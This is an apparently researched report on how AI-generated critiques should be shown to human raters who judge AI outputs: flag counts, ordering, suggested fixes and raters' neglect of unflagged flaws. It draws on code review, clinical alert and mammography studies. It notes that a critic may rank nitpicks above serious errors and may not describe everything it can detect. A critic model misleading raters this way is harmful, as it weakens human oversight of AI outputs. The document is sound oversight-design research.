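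## How many flags should be shown, and in what order?

In the one direct test with AI critiques, raters found more flaws with eight critiques than with four, and took about as long as raters with no help. Nobody appears to have run this test with longer lists, so it is unclear where the benefit ends. Studies of doctors and programmers suggest people act on a smaller share of warnings when they get more, and may overlook problems in whatever comes last. Until there is better evidence, removing duplicates and putting serious flags first is safer than showing only a few, which can hide real flaws.

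### Four critiques or eight

Early in their project, Saunders and colleagues gave raters of summaries no critiques, four or eight. The last column follows from the other two.

| AI critiques offered | Critiques found by raters | Minutes per summary | Minutes per critique found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 6.27 | 8.5 |
| Four | 1.06 | 5.82 | 5.5 |
| Eight | 1.31 | 6.26 | 4.8 |

The first four critiques raised the number found by 0.32, or 0.08 per critique offered. The next four added 0.25, or about 0.06 each. The difference between 0.08 and 0.06 is well within the margin of error, though it could be the start of diminishing returns. The half minute that raters seemed to save with four critiques is also well within the margin of error.

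Unlike the later experiment with planted flaws, the test measured only how many critiques raters reported, not whether they were valid, so we don't know whether the longer list led raters to accept more false flags. The summaries were also no longer than a paragraph. A long report can contain many more flaws, so a ninth or tenth critique might be worth more there.

### Can the critic pick the best one?

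If a critic could reliably recognize its most important critique, the tool could show only that one. Saunders and colleagues tested this by using critiques to choose between answers to the same question. The critic criticized each answer, and a person judged whether the criticism was valid and how severe the flaw was. The researchers then picked the answer with the least severe valid criticism and measured how good the picked answers were. They tried this with three amounts of criticism:

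- one critique of each answer
- the best of eight critiques, according to the model's helpfulness score
- all eight critiques.

Raters made better picks when shown the highest-scoring of eight critiques than when shown a single unselected one, and they made the best picks when shown all eight. The model's score was therefore better than chance at choosing a critique, but raters who saw the whole list caught important flaws that the highest-scoring critique didn't mention. The comparison doesn't account for the extra time it takes to judge eight critiques.

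All three versions did worse than asking the model how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. Even with eight critiques, the model apparently didn't describe everything it could detect.

The researchers warn that the helpfulness score may favor nitpicks over severe flaws. The model learned the score from yes-or-no judgments of whether a critique was valid and helpful, and a correct complaint about spelling gets a "yes" as easily as one about a false claim.

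In one of their published examples, a summary of coronavirus measures in Los Angeles received eight critiques. The highest score, 0.89, went to a complaint that the last sentence was irrelevant. A lower score, 0.78, went to a complaint that the article never said a Navy ship was moving people away from coronavirus hotspots. A rater shown only the top critique would not have seen the one about the factual error.

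### Removing duplicates

Duplicates use up places in the list without telling the rater anything new. In another example from the same paper, a summary misspelled "principles" as "principals". After the program removed duplicates, five critiques were left, all about this word. Two differed only by a period at the end. Two others suggested adding a letter, which would not have fixed the mistake.

Comparing the exact wording is clearly not enough. The code reviewer that Sun and colleagues describe turns each comment into a list of 512 numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares two comments, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

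similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value near 1 means that the comments are about nearly the same thing. The program groups similar comments and keeps one from each group at random. In the spelling example, a random choice could keep a wrong correction and discard the right one, so keeping the comment with the highest score or the best evidence would be better. The tool should also compare locations, because two nearly identical comments may describe the same kind of mistake in two different functions.

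*DeputyDev* (2025) describes another AI code reviewer, which instead combines comments into one summary when several AI agents comment on the same line. This preserves more information than deleting all but one comment, but it could blur the distinction between two separate bugs on that line.

A critic might also repeat itself less if it wrote the whole list at once, because its earlier critiques would be in its context. Saunders and colleagues tried this but went back to separate critiques to keep their experiment simple.

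If one flaw occurs in many places, such as a name misspelled twelve times, a single entry can link to all of them. Combining unrelated flaws into one long comment is less likely to work well. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* found that developers were more likely to act on concise comments that contained a lot of code, and ignored most comments that addressed a proposed change as a whole.

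### Do people ignore warnings when they get too many?

Hospitals and clinics have long worried about alert fatigue, in which staff who see many warnings start to dismiss them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analyzed how 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York responded to 1.27 million computer reminders about matters such as vaccinations and overdue tests. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per patient visit accepted 15.8% of them, while those who received fewer accepted 26.7%.

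After the researchers adjusted for other differences between clinicians, each additional reminder per visit went with a 30% lower acceptance rate. If the additional reminders caused this drop, showing more of them would at some point reduce the total number accepted:

| Reminders per visit | Acceptance rate, compared with a single reminder | Total accepted, compared with a single reminder |
|---|---|---|
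| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 70% | 1.40 |
| 3 | 49% | 1.47 |
| 4 | 34% | 1.37 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.66 |

By this calculation, three reminders would be best, and eight would be worse than one. But the raters of summaries found more flaws when shown eight critiques than when shown four.

The calculation may also be wrong for doctors. The study was observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have had patients for whom fewer of the reminders were appropriate. Nobody checked whether clinicians were right to dismiss reminders. Ancker and colleagues also cite an influential review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that people dismissed.

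About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year. The acceptance rate also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its repeats. A rating tool should therefore avoid showing raters a flag they have already rejected, for example when they return to a revised version of the answer.

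By contrast, clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders also did not generally decline over the following months. This suggests that the number of flags on each output may matter more than the number a rater sees in a year.

Raters also differ from doctors in a way that should make them more tolerant of flags. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, found that clinicians quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's record for another reason. A rater opens an output to judge it, so a flag about that output rarely interrupts their work.

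Asking raters whether they feel overloaded may not reveal a problem. One clinician in the interviews said of their hospital's ineffective alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A rater who has stopped reading the flags could give the same answer. Mixing flags known to be correct into the work is a better test.

Some hospitals have tried software that learns which alerts each person dismisses and stops showing them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of medication alerts, reports that this has worked only in single-site studies. Doing the same for raters would be risky, because the tool would also hide correct flags that they tend to reject by mistake.

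*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial with scientists that is closer to rating, because the comments were AI critiques of a text. An AI system commented on reviews that the scientists had written for a conference, mostly to point out vague criticism. It merged two lists of comments and removed nitpicks to avoid overwhelming reviewers. Almost 19,000 reviews received between 1 and 17 comments each, three to four on average. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in a control group.

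Reviewers who revised their reviews used about two-thirds of the comments, and reviewers with fewer comments used a larger share. This doesn't prove that shorter lists work better, because the system gave more comments to reviews in which it found more problems, and the people who wrote those reviews may have been less diligent. A larger share can also mean fewer improvements, since a reviewer who uses both of two comments makes fewer than one who uses three of six.

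### Does the order matter?

No experiment seems to have changed only the order of AI critiques. The nearest evidence concerns file order in code review. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) had 106 people review a change to five files without telling them that it contained two planted bugs. One bug was in the first file and the other in the last, and the researchers swapped the two files for half the participants.

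| Planted bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that left out one case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing "break" command | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the first bug was statistically significant. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet about three-quarters said the position of the bugs had not affected whether they found them.

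The same experiment gives no sign that people stop looking after they find one bug. Of the 52 participants who found the incomplete condition, half also found the missing command, compared with 44% of the 54 who did not find the condition. If many people had stopped after finding their first bug, the first group should have done worse. However, these participants had to review the whole change. A rater who only has to give an overall score may have good reason to stop after finding a flaw serious enough to decide it.

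In everyday code review, the effect of position seems small. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 proposed changes from 182 projects. Of the files listed first in a change, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. Code review tools usually list files alphabetically, so part of the difference may be due to which files tend to come late in the alphabet.

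The number of files had a clearer effect on attention. With each additional file, the odds that any particular file would get a comment fell by about 8.7%, so ten additional files reduced the odds by about 60%. But files with more comments were no less likely to be involved in later bug fixes, so comments are an imperfect sign of careful checking.

Order may matter less for flags than for files, because a flag already tells the rater where to look. It probably matters more if each flag takes minutes to check, or if the list doesn't fit on the screen, since some raters may not scroll to the end, as happened with GPT-3's longest explanations.

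Sorting flags by expected harm keeps the most important ones from appearing last. If several flags are about equally important, the tool can vary their order between raters so that the same flag isn't always at the bottom. This would also let researchers measure the effect of a flag's position during real work.

In a long output, strictly ranking the flags makes the rater jump back and forth through the text. In an earlier survey by Rahman and colleagues, 66% of code reviewers wanted related files grouped together or an order they could customize. A rating tool could put the few most serious flags at the top and list the rest in text order, which keeps flags about the same passage together.

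### Fixed caps, folding and limits by length

A cap on flags works only as well as the ranking used to choose them. In their test on costly past bugs, Lu and colleagues also tried keeping only the comments that the AI code reviewer had rated most serious.

| Comments kept | Changes whose key bug was caught | Comments that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All that passed the first filter | 33.3% | 92.0% |
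| Top ten | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Top five | 25.9% | 90.2% |
| Top three | 17.8% | 90.0% |

Capping the list at ten comments lost almost none of the important bugs, but capping it at three lost nearly half. The share of false alarms hardly fell as the list got shorter, so the model was not good at rating real bugs above false alarms. The model was Llama 3.1, from 2024, and newer critics may rank their comments better. The test also involved no human reviewers, who might have read three comments more carefully than ten.

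The next table compares three kinds of limit for two invented outputs, a 200-word answer with 6 flags and a 3,000-word report with 30.

| Limit | Short answer | Long report |
|---|---|---|
| At most five flags | 5 shown, 1 hidden | 5 shown, 25 hidden |
| Five flags, the rest behind a "show more" button | 5 shown, 1 a click away | 5 shown, 25 a click away |
| One flag per 100 words | 2 shown, 4 hidden | All 30 shown |

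With the fixed cap, both outputs appear to have five flaws, which could distort the scores. The tool should at least show how many flags it has left out. The limit by length avoids this problem for the report, but it hides most of the flags on the short answer, which has three times as many flaws per word. It also gives the rater of the report 30 flags at once, and raters may not have more patience for a longer text.

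Many raters won't open every folded flag. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes AutoCommenter, a Google tool that warns programmers when their code departs from the company's recommended practices. Programmers hovered over only about half of the warnings in their code editor. The students who read Chinese articles also left some hidden comments unopened. Folding therefore suits minor flags better than serious ones.

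The number of flags is also a crude measure of the work they cause. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) observed professionals who corrected boxes that an AI had drawn around faces in videos. They spent most of their time on a small fraction of the boxes, and rejecting a wrong box was quicker than finding a face the AI had missed. Checking ten spelling corrections may likewise take a rater less time than checking one claim about a proof, so a limit on estimated minutes would reflect the work better than a limit on the number of flags.

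A reasonable starting point is to show every serious flag and fold the minor ones under a label such as "12 minor issues, mostly spelling", so the rater can take them into account without opening each one. For long outputs, the tool can divide the text into parts and show only the flags for the part the rater is judging. To decide how many flags to leave unfolded, a team could randomly assign raters to lists of 4, 8, 16 or 32 flags and count the planted flaws they find and the false flags they accept.

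## Should a suggested fix come with the flag?

A suggested fix can make a flag easier to understand, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether it helps raters tell real flaws from false flags. When people repaired faulty code, good fixes helped them, but poor fixes left them worse off than if they had been told only where the bug was. At Meta, code reviewers took longer when they could see AI-written fixes. Until there is better evidence, it seems safer to ask raters about the flaw first and show the fix afterwards or on request.

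### What a fix adds for someone who only judges

A rater who grades the museum summary doesn't have to correct it, but a suggested fix can help them decide whether a flag is right. If the critic writes only "The opening days are misleading", the rater has to guess what the critic means. "Change 'every day' to 'Tuesday to Sunday'" gives them two phrases to compare with the notice. For an omission, the fix can supply the missing sentence, such as "The top floor is closed until May", which the rater can look for in the notice.

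A fix also shows how much of the output would have to change. A summary that needs three new words is usually better than one that needs rewriting. But the size of the edit is a poor measure of how serious the error is. Changing "with" to "without" in "Take this medicine with alcohol" could save a life, while reordering ten paragraphs might only make an essay more pleasant to read.

### Judging the fix instead of the flaw

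These invented examples show how a fix can lead a rater to the wrong verdict:

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| The rater judges the fix, not the flaw | The critic warns that a function will crash on an empty list and adds a check. The check works, so the rater accepts the flag. An earlier line already rules out empty lists. |
| The rater rejects a real flaw because the fix is bad | The critic wants to change "every day" to "Monday to Saturday". The rater sees that this contradicts the notice and dismisses the flag, although "every day" is wrong too. |
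| The rater accepts a needless change because it reads well | The critic wants to change "with last entry at 16:15" to "and admits its last visitors at 16:15". The rater likes the new wording and marks the summary down for a correct phrase. |

When a flag comes with a suggested fix, the rater has to judge both whether there is a flaw and whether the fix would correct it. If the tool has only one "accept" button, researchers can't tell which question the rater answered.

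Code review data show how often the two answers differ. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by people. They then examined 383 AI suggestions that developers discussed but did not adopt. The last column is an interpretation of their categories, and the share for postponed changes is calculated from the other shares.

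| Why developers did not adopt the AI's fix | Share | Was there a real problem? |
|---|---|---|
| The suggested code was wrong or would break the program | 28.7% | Unclear |
| They fixed the problem in another way | 24.0% | Probably |
| The change was unnecessary or already made | 16.4% | Probably not |
| They said they had fixed it, but the researchers found no matching change | 11.2% | Probably |
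| They preferred another design or style | 10.2% | Unclear |
| They postponed the change | 8.5% | Probably |
| Their reply was unclear | 1.0% | Unclear |

In about 44% of these cases, developers seem to have agreed that something needed fixing but did not use the AI's fix. But about 86% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended without a reply, so the suggestions developers discussed may not be typical.

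The fixes that developers adopted may have included some needless changes. AI suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines of code, compared with 0.09 for human suggestions. AI suggestions also slightly increased the code's complexity, while human suggestions slightly reduced it. These differences are small, and the AI may have been commenting on different kinds of problems than the humans were.

### When reviewers see AI-written fixes

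In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) ran trials at Meta to test who should see suggested fixes. Human reviewers commented on their colleagues' code, and GPT-4o wrote fixes for comments that called for a change. In the first randomized trial, both the reviewer and the author of the code saw the fix. In the second, the tool collapsed the fix for reviewers, who could still open it. Each trial had a control group without AI fixes.

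| Measure | Fix visible to reviewers | Fix collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time the code spent in review | +5.5% | +0.4% |
| Change in time reviewers spent looking at the code | +6.7% | +1.2% |
| Change in total time until the review closed | +3.0% | +0.3% |
| Comments calling for a change that authors resolved with the AI's fix | 10.7% | 10.5% |

Only the first two increases in the middle column were statistically significant. Reviewers said they felt they had to check the AI's fixes before approving the code. Reviews also took longer when the tool displayed more fixes, even if reviewers only looked at them. Collapsing the fixes removed most of the extra time, and code authors still used them about as often.

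Raters might also feel responsible for a fix on their screen. But the reviewers at Meta had written the comments themselves, so they already knew what was wrong, while a rater reading an AI's comment may need a fix to explain the problem. The trials also measured time, not mistakes, so they don't show whether the extra checking was worthwhile.

*Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool that at first showed AI-written edits only to the code's author. Some reviewers were uncomfortable with a model interpreting their comments, so a later version showed them the edit as they typed and let them reject it. The share of all human comments that authors resolved with an AI edit rose from 4.9% to 7.5%. The new version also showed authors the edits without a click and included lower-confidence edits, so the reviewers' check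 may explain only part of the increase.

Reviewers let about 64% of the edits through. But if a reviewer did nothing, the author still received the edit, marked "Reviewed", so the 64% may include edits that nobody checked. Pre-filled flags have the same problem. Frömmgen and colleagues do not report how the change affected review time.

Acceptance rates for fixes, like those for comments, depend on what companies count. At Meta, programmers whose code was under review were shown fixes from a model trained on the company's own code reviews. They used a fix for about 20% of the comments that called for a change, or 29% if only the fixes they were shown are counted. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements Based on Stack Overflow* (2025) cites an acceptance rate of almost 75% for a repair tool at Bloomberg, which showed its fixes to the engineers who knew the code best.

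### Good and bad fixes in repair experiments

*Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (Tao, Kim and colleagues, 2014) offers the closest comparison between a fix and a bare location. The researchers asked 95 students and programmers to repair up to five real bugs. For each bug, participants saw either the name of the faulty section of code, a good fix or a poor fix. The fixes came from early repair programs, and both kinds passed the available tests, but developers and students in an earlier survey had found the good ones more acceptable.

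| What participants saw | Correct repairs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the faulty section | 48% | 17.3 minutes |
| Good fix | 71% | 14.7 minutes |
| Poor fix | 33% | 16.3 minutes |

If *q* is the share of good fixes, these figures imply that showing fixes beats showing only the location when

71*q* + 33(1 − *q*) > 48,

or when at least about 40% of the fixes are good. This threshold applies to repairing code. A participant could succeed by copying a good fix without understanding the bug, so the improvement says little about their judgment. The harm from poor fixes is more relevant to raters. Participants were free to ignore a poor fix, but they still did worse than those who saw only the location.

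Newer repair tools caused a similar problem. Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, gave 40 student programmers fixes that passed all of a project's tests, although some were misleading because they did not fully correct the bug. When the fix was correct, 93.3% of participants repaired the bug, but when it was misleading, 67.5% submitted code that passed the tests and was still faulty. This happened even though participants rated the misleading fixes lower than the correct ones. More experienced programmers were no better at recognizing the misleading fixes.

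Offering several fixes may not solve this. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019), Cambronero, Shen and colleagues showed two groups the faulty line of code and also gave one group five possible fixes, one of which was correct. That group did not produce more correct repairs than the other.

There was a bug in all three experiments. Raters also have to recognize when there isn't one. A convincing fix for a nonexistent bug could be especially misleading, but none of these experiments tested that.

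There is even less evidence about text. Professional translators mostly found highlights without corrections distracting, but Sarti and colleagues did not test the same highlights with corrections. Teaching assistants could edit AI comments that proposed improvements to essays, but nobody compared those comments with versions that only named the problem.

### Critiques that tell a model how to improve

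Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* that critiques were much better for training AI models when they included fixes. People with experience in filmmaking and similar work wrote critiques of AI-written descriptions of videos. A model revised each description, and the person improved the critique until the new description was accurate. The researchers then trained another model on the descriptions and critiques.

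To test what made the critiques useful, the researchers had AI models make them worse in different ways. For example, "The man is wearing black, not white" became "The man is not wearing white". They then trained a model on each version and compared the results. The description and critique scores measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the model's wording matched human-approved text.

| Critiques used for training | Description score | Better of two descriptions identified | Critique score |
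|---|---|---|---|
| Original critiques | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| One necessary correction removed | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| A false point added or substituted | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |

Removing the fixes hurt all three results, though less than leaving out a correction or introducing a mistake. Some of the harm may have come from losing flags, because the researchers replaced any critique that consisted only of a fix with a statement that the description was accurate. The critique scores also favored the original version, because the human critiques used for comparison contained fixes.

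People wrote these critiques and models learned from them, so the results don't show how raters would respond to AI-written fixes. Models and raters also need different things from a critique. Cen and colleagues checked whether an editor could use each critique to improve the answer without consulting the source. By that test, almost half of the critiques in a dataset from Saunders and colleagues lacked a usable fix. One critic, for example, asked for the African Union's response to remarks by Donald Trump but didn't say what that response was. An editor would need the article to add the response, but a rater who had the article could easily check whether it was there and whether the answer had left it out.

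A developer may therefore want fixes for training even if raters never see them. The critic can write a fix for every flag, and the rating tool can store the fixes without showing them.

### Showing the fix later or on request

Raters could first see the critic's comment and answer "Is this a real flaw?", and only then see the fix and answer "Would this change correct it?" A rater could then reject the fix "Monday to Saturday" but still report that "every day" is wrong. If the fix changes the rater's mind about the flaw, the tool should save both answers so researchers can check which was right. Using two steps takes longer, so it may be worth doing only for serious flags.

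Showing the fix on request is quicker, but many people won't open it. In the first tests of Google's tool, authors opened 20% of the edits when the button was in a separate box and about 30% when it was next to the reviewer's comment. This would be a problem only if raters needed the fix to understand the flag. A team could also use the clicks to find unclear comments, since raters would probably open more fixes for those.

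Some flags are hard to judge without a fix. If the critic calls a sentence clumsy, for example, the rater may need to see a better version to decide whether the complaint is fair. In these cases the tool can show the fix with the flag, but the rater should still judge the flaw and the fix separately.

For code, the critic can support a fix with a test that fails on the original code and passes on the corrected version, so the rater has evidence of the flaw as well as a proposed fix. The rater still needs to check that the tested case can happen in practice, because a function may fail on an empty list that it will never receive.

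### An experiment that would isolate the fix

Researchers could test whether fixes help raters by showing randomly assigned groups the same AI comments on the same outputs. One group would see only the comments, another would see the fixes too, and a third would see each fix only after judging the comment. A fourth could see an extra sentence of explanation instead of the fix, to check whether any benefit came just from having more information.

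The flags would need to include good fixes, bad fixes and false flags with convincing rewrites:

| Flag | Sign that the fix helps or does no harm | Sign that the fix misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaw with a correct fix | More raters accept the flag | Fewer raters accept it |
| Real flaw with a wrong fix | At least as many raters accept the flag | Fewer raters accept it |
| False flag with a well-written change | No more raters accept the flag | More raters accept it |

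The researchers should also measure time and the final ratings. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 70% to 80%, they would need about 300 independent judgments of each kind of flag in each group, and more if each rater judged many flags. A team could then weight the results by how often its critic produces each kind of flag, since a display that works well when most fixes are correct may do harm with a weaker critic.

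## Do flags make raters overlook what the AI missed?

Flags can make raters overlook what the AI missed, but results differ between experiments on how often this happens. Developers who started from an AI code review concentrated on the lines it mentioned and found no more of the planted issues than developers without help. In simulated cancer screening, people who used an AI aid missed more unmarked cancers in one experiment but not in another. Showing the marks only after a first unaided look reduced missed cancers overall, but made no clear difference where the AI had marked nothing. Warnings about the AI didn't clearly help in those cases either.

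### Why an unflagged flaw is easy to overlook

A rater who relies too much on a critic can accept a false flag or overlook a flaw that the critic missed. A careful rater can check a false flag, but nothing on the screen points to a missed flaw. Suppose the critic correctly flags "every day" in the museum summary but doesn't notice that the summary leaves out the closed top floor. The rater compares the opening days with the notice, agrees with the flag, and moves on without reading the notice's last sentence.

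Flags could make raters overlook what the AI missed. They draw the rater's attention to the marked places, and the rest of the text may look as if the AI has checked and approved it. Checking flags also takes time that the rater could have spent searching for other problems.

A rater may even notice an unflagged problem but decide it is harmless because the critic didn't mention it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports a similar effect in untrained people who searched mammograms (breast X-rays). When the computer had marked the wrong place, people who noticed the cancer were more likely to mistake it for a benign lump. This did not happen in all of the laboratory's experiments.

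To find out whether flags make people overlook unflagged flaws, researchers have to compare how often people with and without flags find the same unflagged flaws. Showing that people with flags find more of the flagged flaws than the unflagged ones isn't enough, because flags would create that gap just by helping people find the flagged flaws, even if they didn't make anyone miss the others.

### Developers who started from an AI review

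The closest experiment to rating with critiques is in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). In it, 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted one to seven issues in each program, from duplicated code to logic bugs.

Some reviews started from a blank page and others from comments by ChatGPT (GPT-4), which the developers could keep, change or delete. A third set started from reviews that covered every planted issue. The researchers wrote these starting reviews and had ChatGPT rephrase them, to simulate a critic that misses nothing. The analysis covers 24 reviews of each kind. The third row of the table is the difference between the first two rows.

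| Measure | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the supplied review | None supplied | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues the developer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted issues reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that developers commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
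| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers kept most of its comments. Since they reported about 50% of the planted issues in total, they probably found no more than about a fifth of those ChatGPT had missed, whereas developers without AI found half of all planted issues. The estimate of a fifth is rough because it combines an average with a median, and the issues ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too.

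The AI reviews also made developers' comments more alike. In one program, three developers working without an AI review reported eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, while three who started from ChatGPT's review reported three. The number of lines each developer commented on did not clearly differ, so their searches may have become more similar without becoming narrower. When several raters check the same output, they add less to each other's work if they all look in the same places.

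Developers still did some looking of their own. Those with the complete review added 5.6 issues on average, although it already listed every planted issue.

Most of what ChatGPT contributed was minor. Two other developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3, and the planted issues averaged 2.2, while ChatGPT's additional ones averaged 1.6. One serious bug that ChatGPT missed made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. The AI reviews did not save time. The increases in the table were not statistically significant, and Tufano and colleagues warn that their experiment may have been too small to detect some effects.

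GPT-4 is also far behind current models. A better critic would leave fewer flaws for raters to overlook, but raters might search less if the critic rarely missed anything.

### Unmarked cancers in simulated screening

Researchers can test neglect more directly with medical images, because they can paste a cancer into an X-ray and decide whether the computer marks it. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, had people without medical training search thousands of mammograms. In some experiments, a red box usually marked the cancer, but sometimes the box was in the wrong place or missing. Other experiments had no boxes. The table shows the share of cancers that people missed when cancers were rare.

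| Condition | Searching for one kind of cancer | Searching for several kinds of lump |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment without boxes | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Box on the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| No box on this image | 25.8% | 16.3% |

When people were used to having boxes, those who searched for one kind of cancer missed far more of the unmarked cancers, but those who searched for several kinds missed slightly fewer. This may be because the people searching for several kinds had become more willing to report a lump anywhere. They raised false alarms on 32% of the unmarked images without a lump, compared with 13% of images without a lump in the experiment with no boxes.

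These comparisons are between separate experiments, so differences between the participants may also have contributed. The search for one kind of cancer was five times as long with boxes as without them, which could have made people less careful.

People missed a much smaller share of the unmarked cancers when cancers were common. In the search for one kind of cancer, 2% of the images contained it. When half did, people missed only 1.7% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 0.7% in the experiment without boxes. If this also applies to raters, they will overlook unmarked flaws most often when outputs are good and serious flaws are rare.

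Kunar and colleagues also cite a 2012 experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, in which people searched for a letter T among Ls. They missed unmarked targets more often than marked ones, but this could simply mean that the marks helped.

A small eye-tracking study shows that professionals are affected too. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them. Twelve of the images had a lesion but no box.

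| Radiologist | Unmarked lesions found without boxes (of 12) | Unmarked lesions found with boxes (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |

Together the radiologists found 20 of 36 without boxes and 17 of 36 with them, so the average doesn't show how sharply one radiologist's result fell. Radiologist 2 also agreed with the boxes most often and read fastest, typically spending about 5 seconds on a correctly marked image, compared with 13 to 15 for the others. With only twelve images, this could be partly chance. But a team that checks only its raters' average could miss a rater who has stopped searching.

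The eye-tracking results suggest that marks don't always narrow the search. When a box was correct, the radiologists looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs than they did without boxes. But Matsumoto and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers looked at less of the breast when they used AI, although they became more accurate.

### Why did translators catch more unmarked errors?

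The clearest contrary evidence comes from Zouhar and colleagues. Their translators, who worked with AI, caught more of the unmarked planted errors than annotators without AI did. Differences between the two groups may explain some of this, and the task may too.

The translation segments were short, so a translator who checked one marked word would probably read the whole segment anyway, whereas a developer can check a comment on line 40 without reaching line 400. The planted errors were also obvious nonsense, but a function that uses the wrong base looks normal.

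The planted errors were also frequent, appearing in 12 of the 100 segments in each batch, so translators kept seeing that the AI could miss something obvious. The mammogram results suggest that people search better when there is more to find.

Expertise might also help, though only with flaws the rater looks at. Kunar and Watson cite a study in which more experienced radiologists relied less on the computer's marks. But the developers in the code review experiment were experienced too, and the practiced fact-checkers who worked with Jain and colleagues became less accurate when they saw the AI's full output.

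Flags can also help people learn what to look for. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 85 people in which existing comments on code helped reviewers find certain types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. So a critic that flags one wrong date might lead a rater to check the other dates.

### When the answer key has the same blind spots

Researchers can detect neglect only if their answer key includes the flaws that the AI missed. Suppose a key omits 20 real flaws of a certain kind, and a critic trained on the same labels never flags that kind. Raters report 10 of these flaws on their own but only 4 with the critic. Researchers using this key would count all of these reports as false alarms, so the critic would seem to have prevented 6 false alarms when it made raters overlook 6 more real flaws.

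In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis, once with an AI's help and once without. The X-rays came from a public collection, and the AI was trained on that collection's labels. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the same X-rays without seeing the original labels or the AI's answers. They considered 23 of the 50 too ambiguous for a yes-or-no answer.

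| Measure | Original labels, 50 X-rays | New labels, 27 clear X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Judgments that followed a wrong AI answer | 15.6% | 7.8% |

The AI's help produced a statistically significant improvement with the original labels, but the improvement was smaller with the new labels and not significant in the main analysis. Much of the original gain came from the ambiguous X-rays, where the AI steered students toward labels that the new graders would not have given.

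The last row is evidence against hidden over-reliance, because the original labels made over-reliance look more common, not less. Leaving out the ambiguous X-rays reduced the over-reliance rate from 15.6% to 11.4%, and relabeling the rest reduced it to 7.8%. The study also found no sign that the AI and the original labels generally shared errors.

Two X-rays show how over-reliance can stay hidden. The new graders saw arthritis in both, but the original labels and the AI's readings listed none. Students agreed with the AI in 51 judgments of these X-rays, which were correct under the original labels but over-reliance under the new grades. On three other X-rays, the AI had found arthritis where the original labels listed none, and the new grades changed 101 judgments from over-reliance to correct agreement.

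The new labels may be wrong too. The three graders often disagreed about the exact grade, and they may have been stricter than the original labelers. Researchers testing critiques should have experts look for flaws without using the labels that trained the critic, and should report ambiguous cases separately.

### Flags from the start, afterwards or on request

If flags discourage searching, a tool could hide them until the rater has searched alone. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested this with 20 students in each of two experiments. In each condition, students searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The computer marked 60 of the cancers correctly, put its box in the wrong place for 20, and showed no box for the other 20.

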